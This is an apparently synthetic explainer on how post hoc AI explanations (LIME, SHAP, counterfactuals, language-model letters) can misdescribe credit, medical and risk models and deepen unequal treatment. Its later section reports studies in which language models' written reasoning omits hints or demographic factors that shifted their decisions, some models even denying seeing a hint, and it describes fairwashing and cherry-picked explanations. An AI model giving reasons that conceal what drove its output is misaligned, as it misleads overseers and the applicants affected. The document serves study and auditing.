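# Misleading AI explanations in healthcare, finance and criminal justice, and their part in unequal treatment

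## What is an AI explanation, and when does it mislead?

An AI explanation is an account meant to show a person why an AI system produced a particular output. Hospitals use AI systems to help diagnose patients, lenders use them to decide on loans, and courts use them to rate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. These outputs often come with explanations, whose recipients range from doctors and judges to patients and defendants. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that develops such explanations.

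*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of an AI explanation, which is older than the name, to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a large explanation component. The models that predict best are now too complicated for a person to read, so a second program usually produces the explanation after the model has given its output, by working out how that output depends on the inputs. This is called a post hoc explanation. It can mislead either by misdescribing the model or by describing it correctly in a form that the recipient cannot use.

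### One refused loan

A dataset that researchers have used for decades holds 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a model on it to predict bad credit risks, then had language models write refusal letters for applicants the model turned down. One of these applicants had asked to repay over 48 months and had between 0 and 200 marks in a checking account. The model put the likelihood of bad credit risk at 70%. In the letter, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, the biggest factor against the applicant was the length of the loan, since approved applicants averaged around 18 months. The account balance came next. The applicant's credit history had counted in their favour. (No bank sent this letter; it exists only as part of the experiment.)

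If the applicant did receive it, they would want to know the main reasons and then what to do about them. For example, would 24 months have been short enough, or would the application have been rejected anyway because of the balance?

The loan officer, by contrast, has to decide whether to trust the model's predictions at all. Its accuracy on applicants outside the training data was 76%, so the officer has good reason to check. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, suggest that the officer look at what the bank decided about earlier applicants with similar profiles.

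A regulator would learn very little from a single letter. Regulators need to know how the model behaves across all applicants, especially whether it disadvantages people because of a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids lenders to base certain decisions). Even a summary of the whole model may be the wrong thing to ask for. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) compares an explanation that best summarises a credit score on average with one that focuses on the inputs relevant to the regulator's specific concern, and finds that the second is better for both the regulator and the lender.

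A person's job title does not fully determine what kind of explanation they need. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts examining explanations of a refused loan preferred those that covered the single decision to those that covered the whole model, and found them clearer. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may also bring in a lawyer, who needs different information than the client does, according to *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025).

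US law requires less explanation than the German applicant got. A US lender must send a refused applicant an adverse action notice, a letter stating the principal reasons for the refusal. The notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). The rules suggest reasons such as "length of employment" and "limited credit experience" (*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, 2023).

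### Feature attribution, with a worked example

The German letter was based on feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input, or feature, contributed to one output. The two usual methods for calculating them are LIME and SHAP.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's record, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum become the explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes LIME as a local linear stand-in for the model. A linear stand-in fits badly where the model's output curves sharply.

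SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players who earn something together should divide it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs. Imagine a model that uses only income and savings to score applicants from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. The score is 0.50 when neither input is known, 0.40 when only income is known, 0.45 when only savings are known, and 0.20 when both are known. When an input is "unknown", the program fills the gap with values drawn at random from other people in the data, as the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes.

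The applicant's score fell by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.20. The share of that drop due to income depends on which input the program reveals first, so the method averages the results from both orders.

| Order | Change when income becomes known | Change when savings become known |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 to 0.40, or −0.10 | 0.40 to 0.20, or −0.20 |
| Savings first | 0.45 to 0.20, or −0.25 | 0.50 to 0.45, or −0.05 |
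| Average | −0.175 | −0.125 |

The two averages sum to −0.30, exactly the distance between the starting score and the final one. For a model with $n$ inputs, the general formula for input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other inputs, $|S|$ is the number of inputs in the set, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$.

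Without the protected characteristics, the German model has 17 inputs. Each can be known or unknown, which makes 131,072 combinations. Many programs therefore average over a large sample of orderings of the inputs instead of all of them, an option that *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* mentions when it defines the method.

The attribution of −0.175 is easy to misread. Income lowered the score by 0.10 on its own and by 0.25 once savings were known. The attribution matches neither figure because income and savings together lowered the score by 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits that extra 0.15 evenly between them. The attribution also doesn't show how much more the applicant would have to earn to get the loan.

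### Pictures, similar cases, what-ifs and letters

For images, an explanation may be a saliency map, a heat map marking the parts of the picture that most affected the output. On a chest X-ray, it might highlight a patch over one lung. The map doesn't show what the model detected there, so the radiologist has to infer it and may read more into the patch than the map supports.

Another approach is to show similar cases, such as earlier patients with the same diagnosis or earlier applicants with the same profile. This suits people who already reason from precedent, which is why Arya and colleagues propose it for doctors and loan officers. It works less well for other audiences. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused them because their credit score resembled "Person B". The applicant learns almost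 nothing from this, although an engineer might find it helpful.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. The program searches for the smallest change to the inputs that flips the decision, and which change counts as smallest depends on how the designer weighs, say, a year of employment against a thousand dollars of income. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) gives an example. Judith, who earns $30,000 and has the worst credit rating, F, asks for $5,600 to start a business, and the algorithm rejects her application. The counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan with a rating of C. A fuller version adds that she could reach a C within six months by setting up automatic payments on her credit card. This version tries to offer recourse, which is a change a person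 can make to turn a refusal into an approval.

The newest form of explanation is text written by a language model. In the German experiment, the model received the applicant's details and the three largest SHAP scores and turned them into a letter. A language model can also explain its own output without a separate method, which researchers call a self-explanation. People without technical training find text the easiest form to understand, and Van den Bulck and colleagues cite studies in which lay readers preferred such letters to the raw scores. But what the language model learned in training can override the scores it is supposed to report.

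### Faithfulness and fit

Two different things can go wrong, then, and the difference matters because the remedies have little in common.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually does. Researchers measure it in several ways, which do not always agree. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a post hoc explanation can never be completely faithful, because a second model that matched the first in every respect would replace it. This argument is strong against explanations meant to reproduce a whole model, but weaker against a counterfactual, which makes one narrow claim. Anyone with access to the model can change Judith's rating to a C and run the model again to check whether she would have passed.

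Fit is how well an explanation suits the recipient's purpose, knowledge and situation. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts recipients by their knowledge of the field and of the technology. Doctors and bankers know their field well but the technology poorly. Patients and bank customers know little of either, and they are also the people the decision affects. Purpose can matter as much as knowledge. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop on a diagnosis tool in which many doctors said they would prefer alternative hypotheses to the attribution scores the designers had built in. There was nothing wrong with the scores, but they didn't give the doctors the information they wanted.

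Bove and colleagues similarly divide failures into those of the system and those that arise when users interpret it, and they want developers to check faithfulness first. This order makes sense because there is little point in making a false explanation easier to read. But users can still misinterpret a faithful explanation. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who rejects a plea agreement after seeing that the most important features in a risk prediction were the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record. The model had rated the defendant low risk and the list of features was accurate, but the judge assumed that the important features were signs of danger.

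The opposite failure may be harder to catch, because the recipient has no reason to complain. Van den Bulck and colleagues call it a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the underlying scores. In the German data, three facts that sound bad, including having no checking account, usually count in an applicant's favour, so a refused applicant would probably find a false account of them more convincing than the true one. OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini never described these facts correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94% of the time.

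Even a faithful explanation that its recipient fully understands may not answer the question they have in mind. An applicant may want to know why they are not creditworthy, which is a question about their finances, when the explanation covers only why the model refused them. Martens and colleagues report that even data scientists with experience in causal inference struggle to keep these two questions apart. In the case of the 48-month loan, perhaps people who are short of money tend to ask for longer terms. The length of the loan would then be a proxy, an input that stands in for a trait or quantity the model does not use directly. After reading the letter, the applicant reapplies for 24 months, and the model approves the loan. The new application scores better, but the loan is harder to repay because borrowing the same sum over half the time roughly doubles the monthly payments.

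### Seven ways for an explanation to go wrong

Martens and colleagues list seven faults and illustrate each with a credit decision. Most of the faults are easy to classify as problems of either faithfulness or fit, although the list is not divided that way.

| Fault | Credit example | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The bank cites employment stability, which the model does not use | Faithfulness |
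| Irrelevant | The bank lists every available input, though most had no effect on this decision | Fit |
| Unstable | Two runs of approximate SHAP, with different random seeds, pick out different "important" inputs | Faithfulness |
| Incoherent | An applicant with no technical training gets SHAP scores as the reason for refusal | Fit |
| Revealing | The applicant learns that an income above $3,000 would have meant approval, which discloses the bank's threshold | Neither, for the applicant |
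| Unnecessary | A refused applicant gets the top 100 inputs, when $200 more income would have been enough | Fit |
| Cherry-picked | The bank tells a woman she needed an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller, and hides that the model would have approved her as a man | Faithfulness, by omission |

The "revealing" case is the odd one out. The applicant gets a true statement in a form that anyone can use, and the party with a grievance is the bank. In the journal version, Martens and colleagues (2026) reworded the example so that the $3,000 is the edge of an income band, which happened to decide this case. Either way, a fault from the lender's side can be exactly what the applicant was hoping for. (The fault looks different when the explanation exposes other people's data, as a display of similar patients might.)

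Instability does not always mean that an explanation is inaccurate. Bove and colleagues observe that a faithful explanation may differ sharply between two similar applicants if the model itself treats them very differently. In the example above, however, the applicant and the model stay the same and only the random seed changes, so at least one of the two lists must be a poor approximation.

Cherry-picking is the most troubling of the seven for questions of discrimination, and it involves no false statement. The conditions the bank gave the woman would together have led to approval, but many different counterfactuals can be true of one refusal, and someone chooses which to send. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes this kind of deliberate deception from accidental deception, and describes a grey area between them where people knowingly ignore or exploit a method's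 limits. A lender who knows that SHAP results vary between runs and keeps the most convenient run would be in that area.

All seven examples are invented. Martens and colleagues call for studies of how often each fault occurs and how much damage it does, so the list is best read as a set of faults to look for.

### Four routes to unequal treatment

An explanation deepens inequality between groups only if it harms some people more than others. This might happen in four ways, all of which are hypotheses. The opposite hypothesis has a long history. When Congress extended the US credit rules in 1976, the Senate reasoned that lenders who have to explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate.

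The evidence on these questions varies widely in strength. Some studies measure harm to a group, such as more wrong diagnoses for Black patients than for white patients. Others measure errors in the explanations, or in the decisions people make with them, without comparing groups. Much of the literature only infers harm. For example, Dhar and colleagues write that explanations misaligned with users' needs or social context can reinforce inequities in healthcare, finance and criminal justice, but they base this on earlier arguments, not on their own measurements.

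An explanation may be less accurate for one group than for another. A method like LIME approximates the model around a single person, and the approximation may be worse if the training data contain few similar people. Researchers call it a fidelity gap when an explanation reproduces the model's outputs better for one group than for another. Language models can create a gap in accuracy in a different way. GPT-4o mini put checking-account status first in its German letters whether or not it was the top factor. Because it was the top factor less often for women, the letters gave the correct main reason 65% of the time for women and 90% for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no such gaps in faithfulness. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not show the letters to applicants, so any harm from GPT-4o mini's gap is still an inference.

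Recipients may also differ in how well they can judge an explanation. The danger is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Bove and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a system more when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. A specialist may notice that the stated reason makes no medical sense when a patient may not. This is a gap between professionals and the public, which doesn't by itself imply a gap by race or sex. It would become a gap between social groups if, for instance, one group had less schooling and relied more on explanations with no professional to check them. Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications, found no quantitative measure of whether groups are equally able to understand and act on an explanation. Experiments with people are therefore needed to establish whether groups differ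 in this ability.

Two applicants may receive equally accurate letters and understand them equally well, but have different means to act on them. One household may be able to "increase your income by $15,000", an example from Popoola and Sheppard, while another cannot. Contesting the decision takes time and often a lawyer, and the organisation on the other side usually holds more of the power. It isn't obvious how much of this to blame on the explanation, because the same inequality would exist if the bank had given no reasons. Comparing the same groups with and without the explanation would show its effect. If the better-off gain more from the letter, it has widened the gap, even if nobody ended up worse off.

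Finally, an explanation might make a biased output look justified. Dhar and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital model that predicts which heart-failure patients will soon be readmitted. Its inputs include earlier admissions and medication, which may both partly reflect how much money a patient has. If the explanation lists "prior hospitalisations" first, a clinician may see an ordinary medical reason and look no further, even if the explanation is faithful. The same explanation could instead help expose the bias, if the clinician recognised the input as a proxy for poverty and overruled the model. An experiment can test which effect occurs by giving people a model with a known bias, showing the explanation to only some of them, and comparing how unequal the two groups' decisions are.

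## Why can an explanation misdescribe the model it explains?

A post hoc explanation can misdescribe a model without anyone intending it to, because the explanation is partly an approximation and also depends on choices that the model does not determine.

### A simpler model as a stand-in

When a model has only one input, LIME's weighted sum is a straight line. Suppose a lender's model looks only at the share of their credit limit that applicants are using, and scores them 1 below 50% and 0 from 50% upwards. An applicant at 60% scores 0 and is refused. LIME makes copies of the record, with usage spread evenly between 40% and 80%, and fits a line to their scores, with every copy counting equally here for simplicity. The line falls by 0.028 for each percentage point of usage. It therefore predicts that cutting usage to 55% would raise the score by 0.14, but the score would stay at 0. For a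 cut to 45%, the line predicts a rise of 0.42, but the score would rise by 1.

The line shows the right input and the right direction of its effect, but the wrong size. This error matters little to an applicant who only wants to know why they were refused, but a lot to one who wants to know how far to pay down a card balance.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, rejected LIME for explaining credit refusals. The researchers wanted to explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with someone the bank would approve. LIME approximates the credit model with a straight line fitted around the refused applicant, and that line can be inaccurate for the approved applicant if the two are very different.

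LIME also reports how well its line fits, but this measure may not reveal that its attributions have changed. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then rounded everyone's age into broad bands before the model received it. LIME's measure of fit stayed almost constant even where its attributions changed. SHAP was more sensitive to the rounding. Depending on the bands, its attribution for age changed substantially for 45 to 94% of people while the model's prediction stayed the same. Patel doesn't count this as an error by SHAP, because the model was receiving a different age. The order of the most important inputs also barely changed.

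### Compared with whom?

SHAP fills in unknown inputs using the records of a group of people, called the baseline or background. Choosing a different group can change the main reason given for a refusal.

The main reason given for refusing someone credit can change with the group they are compared with, even when the applicant and the model stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) show this with simulated credit records in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of their revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the missed payments were the biggest factor. Sudjianto and Burakov then used a comparison group who had also just passed but had payment histories more like the applicant's. This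 group was using only 27% of its revolving credit on average, and credit use became the biggest factor.

Both answers are correct for their own baselines. Each baseline defines a different quantity, so more computing power would not resolve the difference. A letter that gives the main reason without the baseline can mislead the applicant, who will probably assume that only one answer was possible.

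Lenders can compare a refused applicant with several baselines. Nair and colleagues describe a common practice of using an imaginary applicant who has the best or nearly the best value on every input, and suggest that the median might be more reasonable. The most useful baseline for the applicant is the nearest profile that the bank would approve, perhaps counting only the inputs that the applicant can change. But this baseline would differ from one applicant to the next, which the bank may find harder to explain to its customers.

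### Inputs that move together

A model might receive an applicant's race and postcode but use only the postcode, in a town so segregated that each reveals the other. When SHAP treats the postcode as unknown, it can substitute postcodes drawn from everyone in the data. Knowing the applicant's race then doesn't change the expected score, so race gets an attribution of zero. SHAP can instead draw postcodes only from people of the same race. Race then reveals the postcode, and therefore the score, so the two inputs get equal attributions.

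Both answers have a drawback for someone checking for discrimination. The zero accurately describes the program, which would give the same score if only the race entry changed, but it hides that the refusals fall along racial lines. The equal split exposes the proxy but gives credit to an input the model doesn't use. Patel cites a 2020 paper in which Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". They conclude that neither is right for every purpose.

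Drawing replacement values from everyone also produces impossible records. The share of a credit limit in use is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing the limit alone makes the three figures inconsistent. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats applicants who could not exist and were not in its training data. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating the balance, the limit and the share in use as a single block.

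Related inputs also cause problems for the method of removing one input at a time and measuring how much information is lost. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a credit record that contains two copies of the same information about late payments. Removing either copy loses nothing, because the other remains. Each copy therefore appears worthless, although the late payments may be the best predictor in the record. SHAP averages over both orders of removing the copies and divides the importance equally between them, so an important fact can rank lower in the list of reasons because the lender recorded it twice.

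### A different answer on the next run

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and the same people, with a new random sample of 100 background records each time. For one refused applicant in the German loan data, whom they call Alice, the top three reasons in one run were the loan amount, her existing credit lines and the loan length. In another run, they were her savings, checking account and credit history.

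Alice's case is extreme. For the same kind of model on the German data, the leading reason stayed the same in about 96% of runs. But on a larger credit dataset, two runs gave different leading reasons 42.9% of the time.

The attributions changed very little between runs. But when several inputs have nearly equal attributions, a tiny change can reorder them, and a letter that lists only the top reasons may then give a different explanation. Rankings also changed for applicants whose outcome the model predicted with near certainty, so high confidence does not guarantee a stable explanation.

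This is the easiest cause of misdescription to reduce, since a larger background sample makes the results steadier, but it takes more computing time. Generating one explanation for each of 9,000 people, with only 100 background records, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A lender could also fix the random seed so that the program makes the same random choices every time, which would make a letter repeatable but no more accurate.

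A method that needs less computation summarises the background data as a small number of typical records. Hwang and colleagues found that this made the runs agree far more closely, but on the larger credit dataset the top three reasons differed markedly from those based on the full background in 78 to 90% of comparisons. An auditor who checks only whether an explanation stays the same could therefore approve a method that consistently gives different reasons from those based on the full data.

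LIME adds random variation of its own because it creates altered copies of the input at random. In Patel's experiment, it was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP, although the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation.

### Methods that disagree

Even without random variation, different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had run into such disagreements. One interviewee described a refused loan where one method indicated that a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal and another indicated that it had counted against it.

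Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on the German loan data and on records from COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending whose use of race is disputed. They took enough samples to keep random variation small. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the German data, possibly because it has 20 inputs instead of 7.

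Explanations of the same decision can differ partly because the methods calculate different things. LIME calculates a slope, which is how steeply the model's output changes with an input. SHAP calculates an input's share of the difference between the output for this person and a baseline output. In a simple additive model, an applicant with an exactly average income gets a SHAP attribution of zero for income, however steep the slope. An applicant who receives either figure as "how much your income mattered" can't tell which one it is.

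The data scientists had no agreed way to choose. In a separate 2022 study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners and researchers conflicting explanations of the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. More recent results from Hwang and colleagues show that using one method consistently would not remove the problem.

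Counterfactual explanations also differ, even though each can be true of the model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, gives the example of a refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. To turn the refusal into an approval, one program only added a bank account, a second raised the figure for other investments, and a third changed all 14 entries in the record, including the applicant's sex.

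### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

It is hard to choose the most faithful explanation because there are many ways to measure faithfulness. Barr and colleagues compared some of them on tabular data in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), and noted that the variety leaves users unsure how to proceed. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove that three well-known measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

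Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output that needs explaining, given inputs $x$. Infidelity tests whether the attributions $\phi$ predict what happens when the inputs change:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $I$ is a change to the inputs, which the tester draws at random from a chosen set. The term $\phi^{\top} I$ is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the square brackets hold the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

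The other two measures ignore the sizes of the attributions and look only at the set $R$ of inputs that the explanation picks out as most important:

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

The input $x^{R}$ keeps only the chosen inputs $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps all the others. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when the model has only the chosen inputs. A small drop is better because it means those inputs are nearly enough by themselves. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the chosen inputs are missing, and here a large drop is better.

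To prove their point, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model that has four inputs and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, taking the two inputs with the highest attributions as the set $R$.

| Attributions for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
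|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attributions in the first row match the four drops exactly, so the infidelity is 0, but this explanation comes last on both of the other measures. The model's score drops by 19, to 1, when only inputs 1 and 2 are kept, and by 14, to 6, when only those two are removed. Input 1 has a large effect, but mostly in combination with other inputs, and removing one input at a time cannot show this.

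One constructed example shows that such reversals are possible but doesn't show that they are common. Still, it undermines any claim that an explanation is "faithful" if the claim doesn't specify the measure used. Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the three measures is defective. A list of attributions could be a prediction about what happens when inputs change, a list of inputs the output depends on, or a list of inputs that are enough to produce it. Each measure tests a different one of these claims, and which claim matters depends on what the explanation is for.

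### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

Shanklin and colleagues use as a test case the procedure that Nair and colleagues designed at Wells Fargo for adverse action notices. The bank later filed a patent application for it, but that doesn't establish that real applicants receive its results. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and measures the gap between them in the logarithm of the odds of default, or log-odds. It divides this gap among groups of related inputs by averaging each group's contribution over every order in which the groups could be changed from one profile's values to the other's, as SHAP does. The groups with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

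Shanklin and colleagues first object to the reference Nair and colleagues chose for their illustration, a favourable profile at the 75th percentile on every input. The notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short, so a reference much closer to the pass mark would suit it better. The procedure allows such a reference, so the objection is easy to meet.

Inputs that act together are harder to explain. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 regardless of the other inputs, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect evenly, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and recent applications, although the combination it leaves out had a larger effect than either.

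But correcting either of the two omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either stated factor. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking the factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither factor. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule, but ask whoever uses the ranking to justify it by the purpose of the notice. Their figures are invented, so how often real notices omit the most useful reason remains unknown.

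### Room to pick a flattering explanation

The institution chooses a method, a baseline, a way to treat related inputs and perhaps a measure of faithfulness. Different choices can produce different explanations, many of them technically correct. Goethals and colleagues argue that this does little harm when the people giving and receiving the explanation want the same thing, as when a company's own data scientists are looking for faults in its model. But a bank's interests conflict with those of an applicant who suspects discrimination. The bank has a reason to prefer the explanation that reflects best on it, and the applicant sees only the one the bank provides.

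Fairwashing is the deliberate use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. It can keep people from contesting a discriminatory decision, because they never learn that it was discriminatory.

Even an honest institution's choices can have a similar effect. A team might try several baselines and keep one because its reasons sound sensible. Goethals and colleagues describe what institutions could do and why they might want to, but do not measure how often they do it, so any harm to a particular group is an inference. Having many possible explanations could also help applicants, if the lender sent them several instead of one.

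### Language models that explain their own decisions

When a language model turns attributions into a letter, all of these problems remain, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that fluent writing makes an unfounded reason more persuasive. A language model that makes the decision itself can also write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, but then there are no attributions to check the text against.

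Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's written reasoning can omit what changed its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave models questions with added text that hinted at a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the hint, but their reasoning did not mention it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits this as the founding demonstration of the problem in modern language models. It also describes later work on models trained to reason at length, some of which denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers.

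A researcher who plants a hint knows what to look for, but in a real decision the factor an explanation leaves out could be anything in the application. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for such factors and applied it to decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions.

To search for unmentioned biases, Arcuschin and colleagues first have a language model read 30 applications and suggest factors that might influence a decision, such as an applicant's gender or the formality of their writing. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning. A factor counts as an unmentioned bias if, among the pairs in which the decision changed, the changes go one way more often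 than chance would explain and the factor appears as a justification in the reasoning for no more than 30% of those pairs.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved the other in a pair that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning never mentioned religion, and treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the first case and acceptable in the second. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

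Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how many of them had each unmentioned bias, and by how many percentage points it raised the acceptance rate. A dash means the study reports no unmentioned effect for that task.

| Factor that helped the applicant | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
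|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Black or other minority name or identity | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 |
| Minority religion | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Better English | – | 3 models, 2.1 to 4.8 | – |
| More formal writing | – | 2 models, 3.3 to 4.4 | – |
| Speaking Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |

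Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Many people would expect the reverse from a biased lender or employer. The language effects may differ, since a preference for better English could disadvantage recent immigrants, but the study did not test this. An earlier study of the same CVs by Karvonen and Marks (2025) also found that models favoured women and Black candidates, with larger effects of 6 to 12 points. Arcuschin and colleagues think their own effects are smaller partly because the models reasoned before answering. They regard their figures as lower bounds because they set a strict standard of proof.

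One reason for caution about the results is that changing a name can change more than race or gender. A quality check discarded 42% of the proposed factors because the altered applications also differed in other ways. Some flawed pairs may have passed the check, which could even affect the direction of a bias. About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The loan and university applications were synthetic, and the hiring test used a single software engineering job, so the preference for women might not hold for nurses or chief executives. The search also finds only the factors that a language model proposes.

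Another language model judged whether the reasoning cited a factor, and it agreed with human readers 84% of the time. In most of its mistakes, it reported a mention that was not there, so it probably missed some hidden biases rather than reporting false ones. To test the whole search, Arcuschin and colleagues gave one model secret instructions to favour or disfavour particular factors. The search detected 85% of these planted biases.

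The study uses "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair, and presents each result as a candidate for an audit, not as a finding of discrimination. It measured differences in how models treat groups, along with reasoning that doesn't mention those differences. No real applicant lost a loan, and no loan officer read the reasoning, so the results cannot show how much the omission would mislead anyone.

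Training a model to reason does not appear to stop its explanations from leaving out biases. In loan decisions, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, showed as many unmentioned biases as a related model without that training, though the two sets of biases differed.

Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models. Its reasoning mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, the search found no unmentioned biases in Grok, mainly because its reasoning mentioned most of the demographic factors. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the underlying biases were still there. In loan decisions, Grok's reasoning often dismissed an applicant's background as irrelevant, which the search also counted as a mention. Such a dismissal would probably reassure a loan officer, but it doesn't establish that the applicant's background had no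 effect.

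## Are explanations less accurate for some groups of people?

An explanation method that is accurate on average can still be much less accurate for one group. Since 2022, researchers have measured gaps ranging from almost zero to more than 20 percentage points. They still know little about whether these gaps affect anyone's decisions.

### Two ways to measure the gap

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats an explanation as a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The explanation's fidelity, in its simplest form, is how often the two models give the same output.

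Suppose a lender has 900 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. A simple model reproduces the lender's decisions for 855 people in group A (95%) and 70 in group B (70%). Its overall fidelity is 925 out of 1,000, or 92.5%, which looks good only because group B is small.

One measure of the gap is the overall fidelity minus that of the worst-served group, which here is 22.5 points. The other is the average absolute difference between pairs of groups. With only one pair, that is 95 − 70, or 25 points. If $F$ is the overall fidelity, $F_g$ the fidelity for group $g$, and $G$ the number of groups, the two measures are

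$$\Delta = \max_g\,(F - F_g), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{g<h}\lvert F_g - F_h\rvert.$$

A group's gap from the average depends on the sizes of the groups. If A and B had 500 members each and the same fidelities as before, overall fidelity would be 82.5%, and group B would be only 12.5 points below it. The difference between the groups would still be 25 points.

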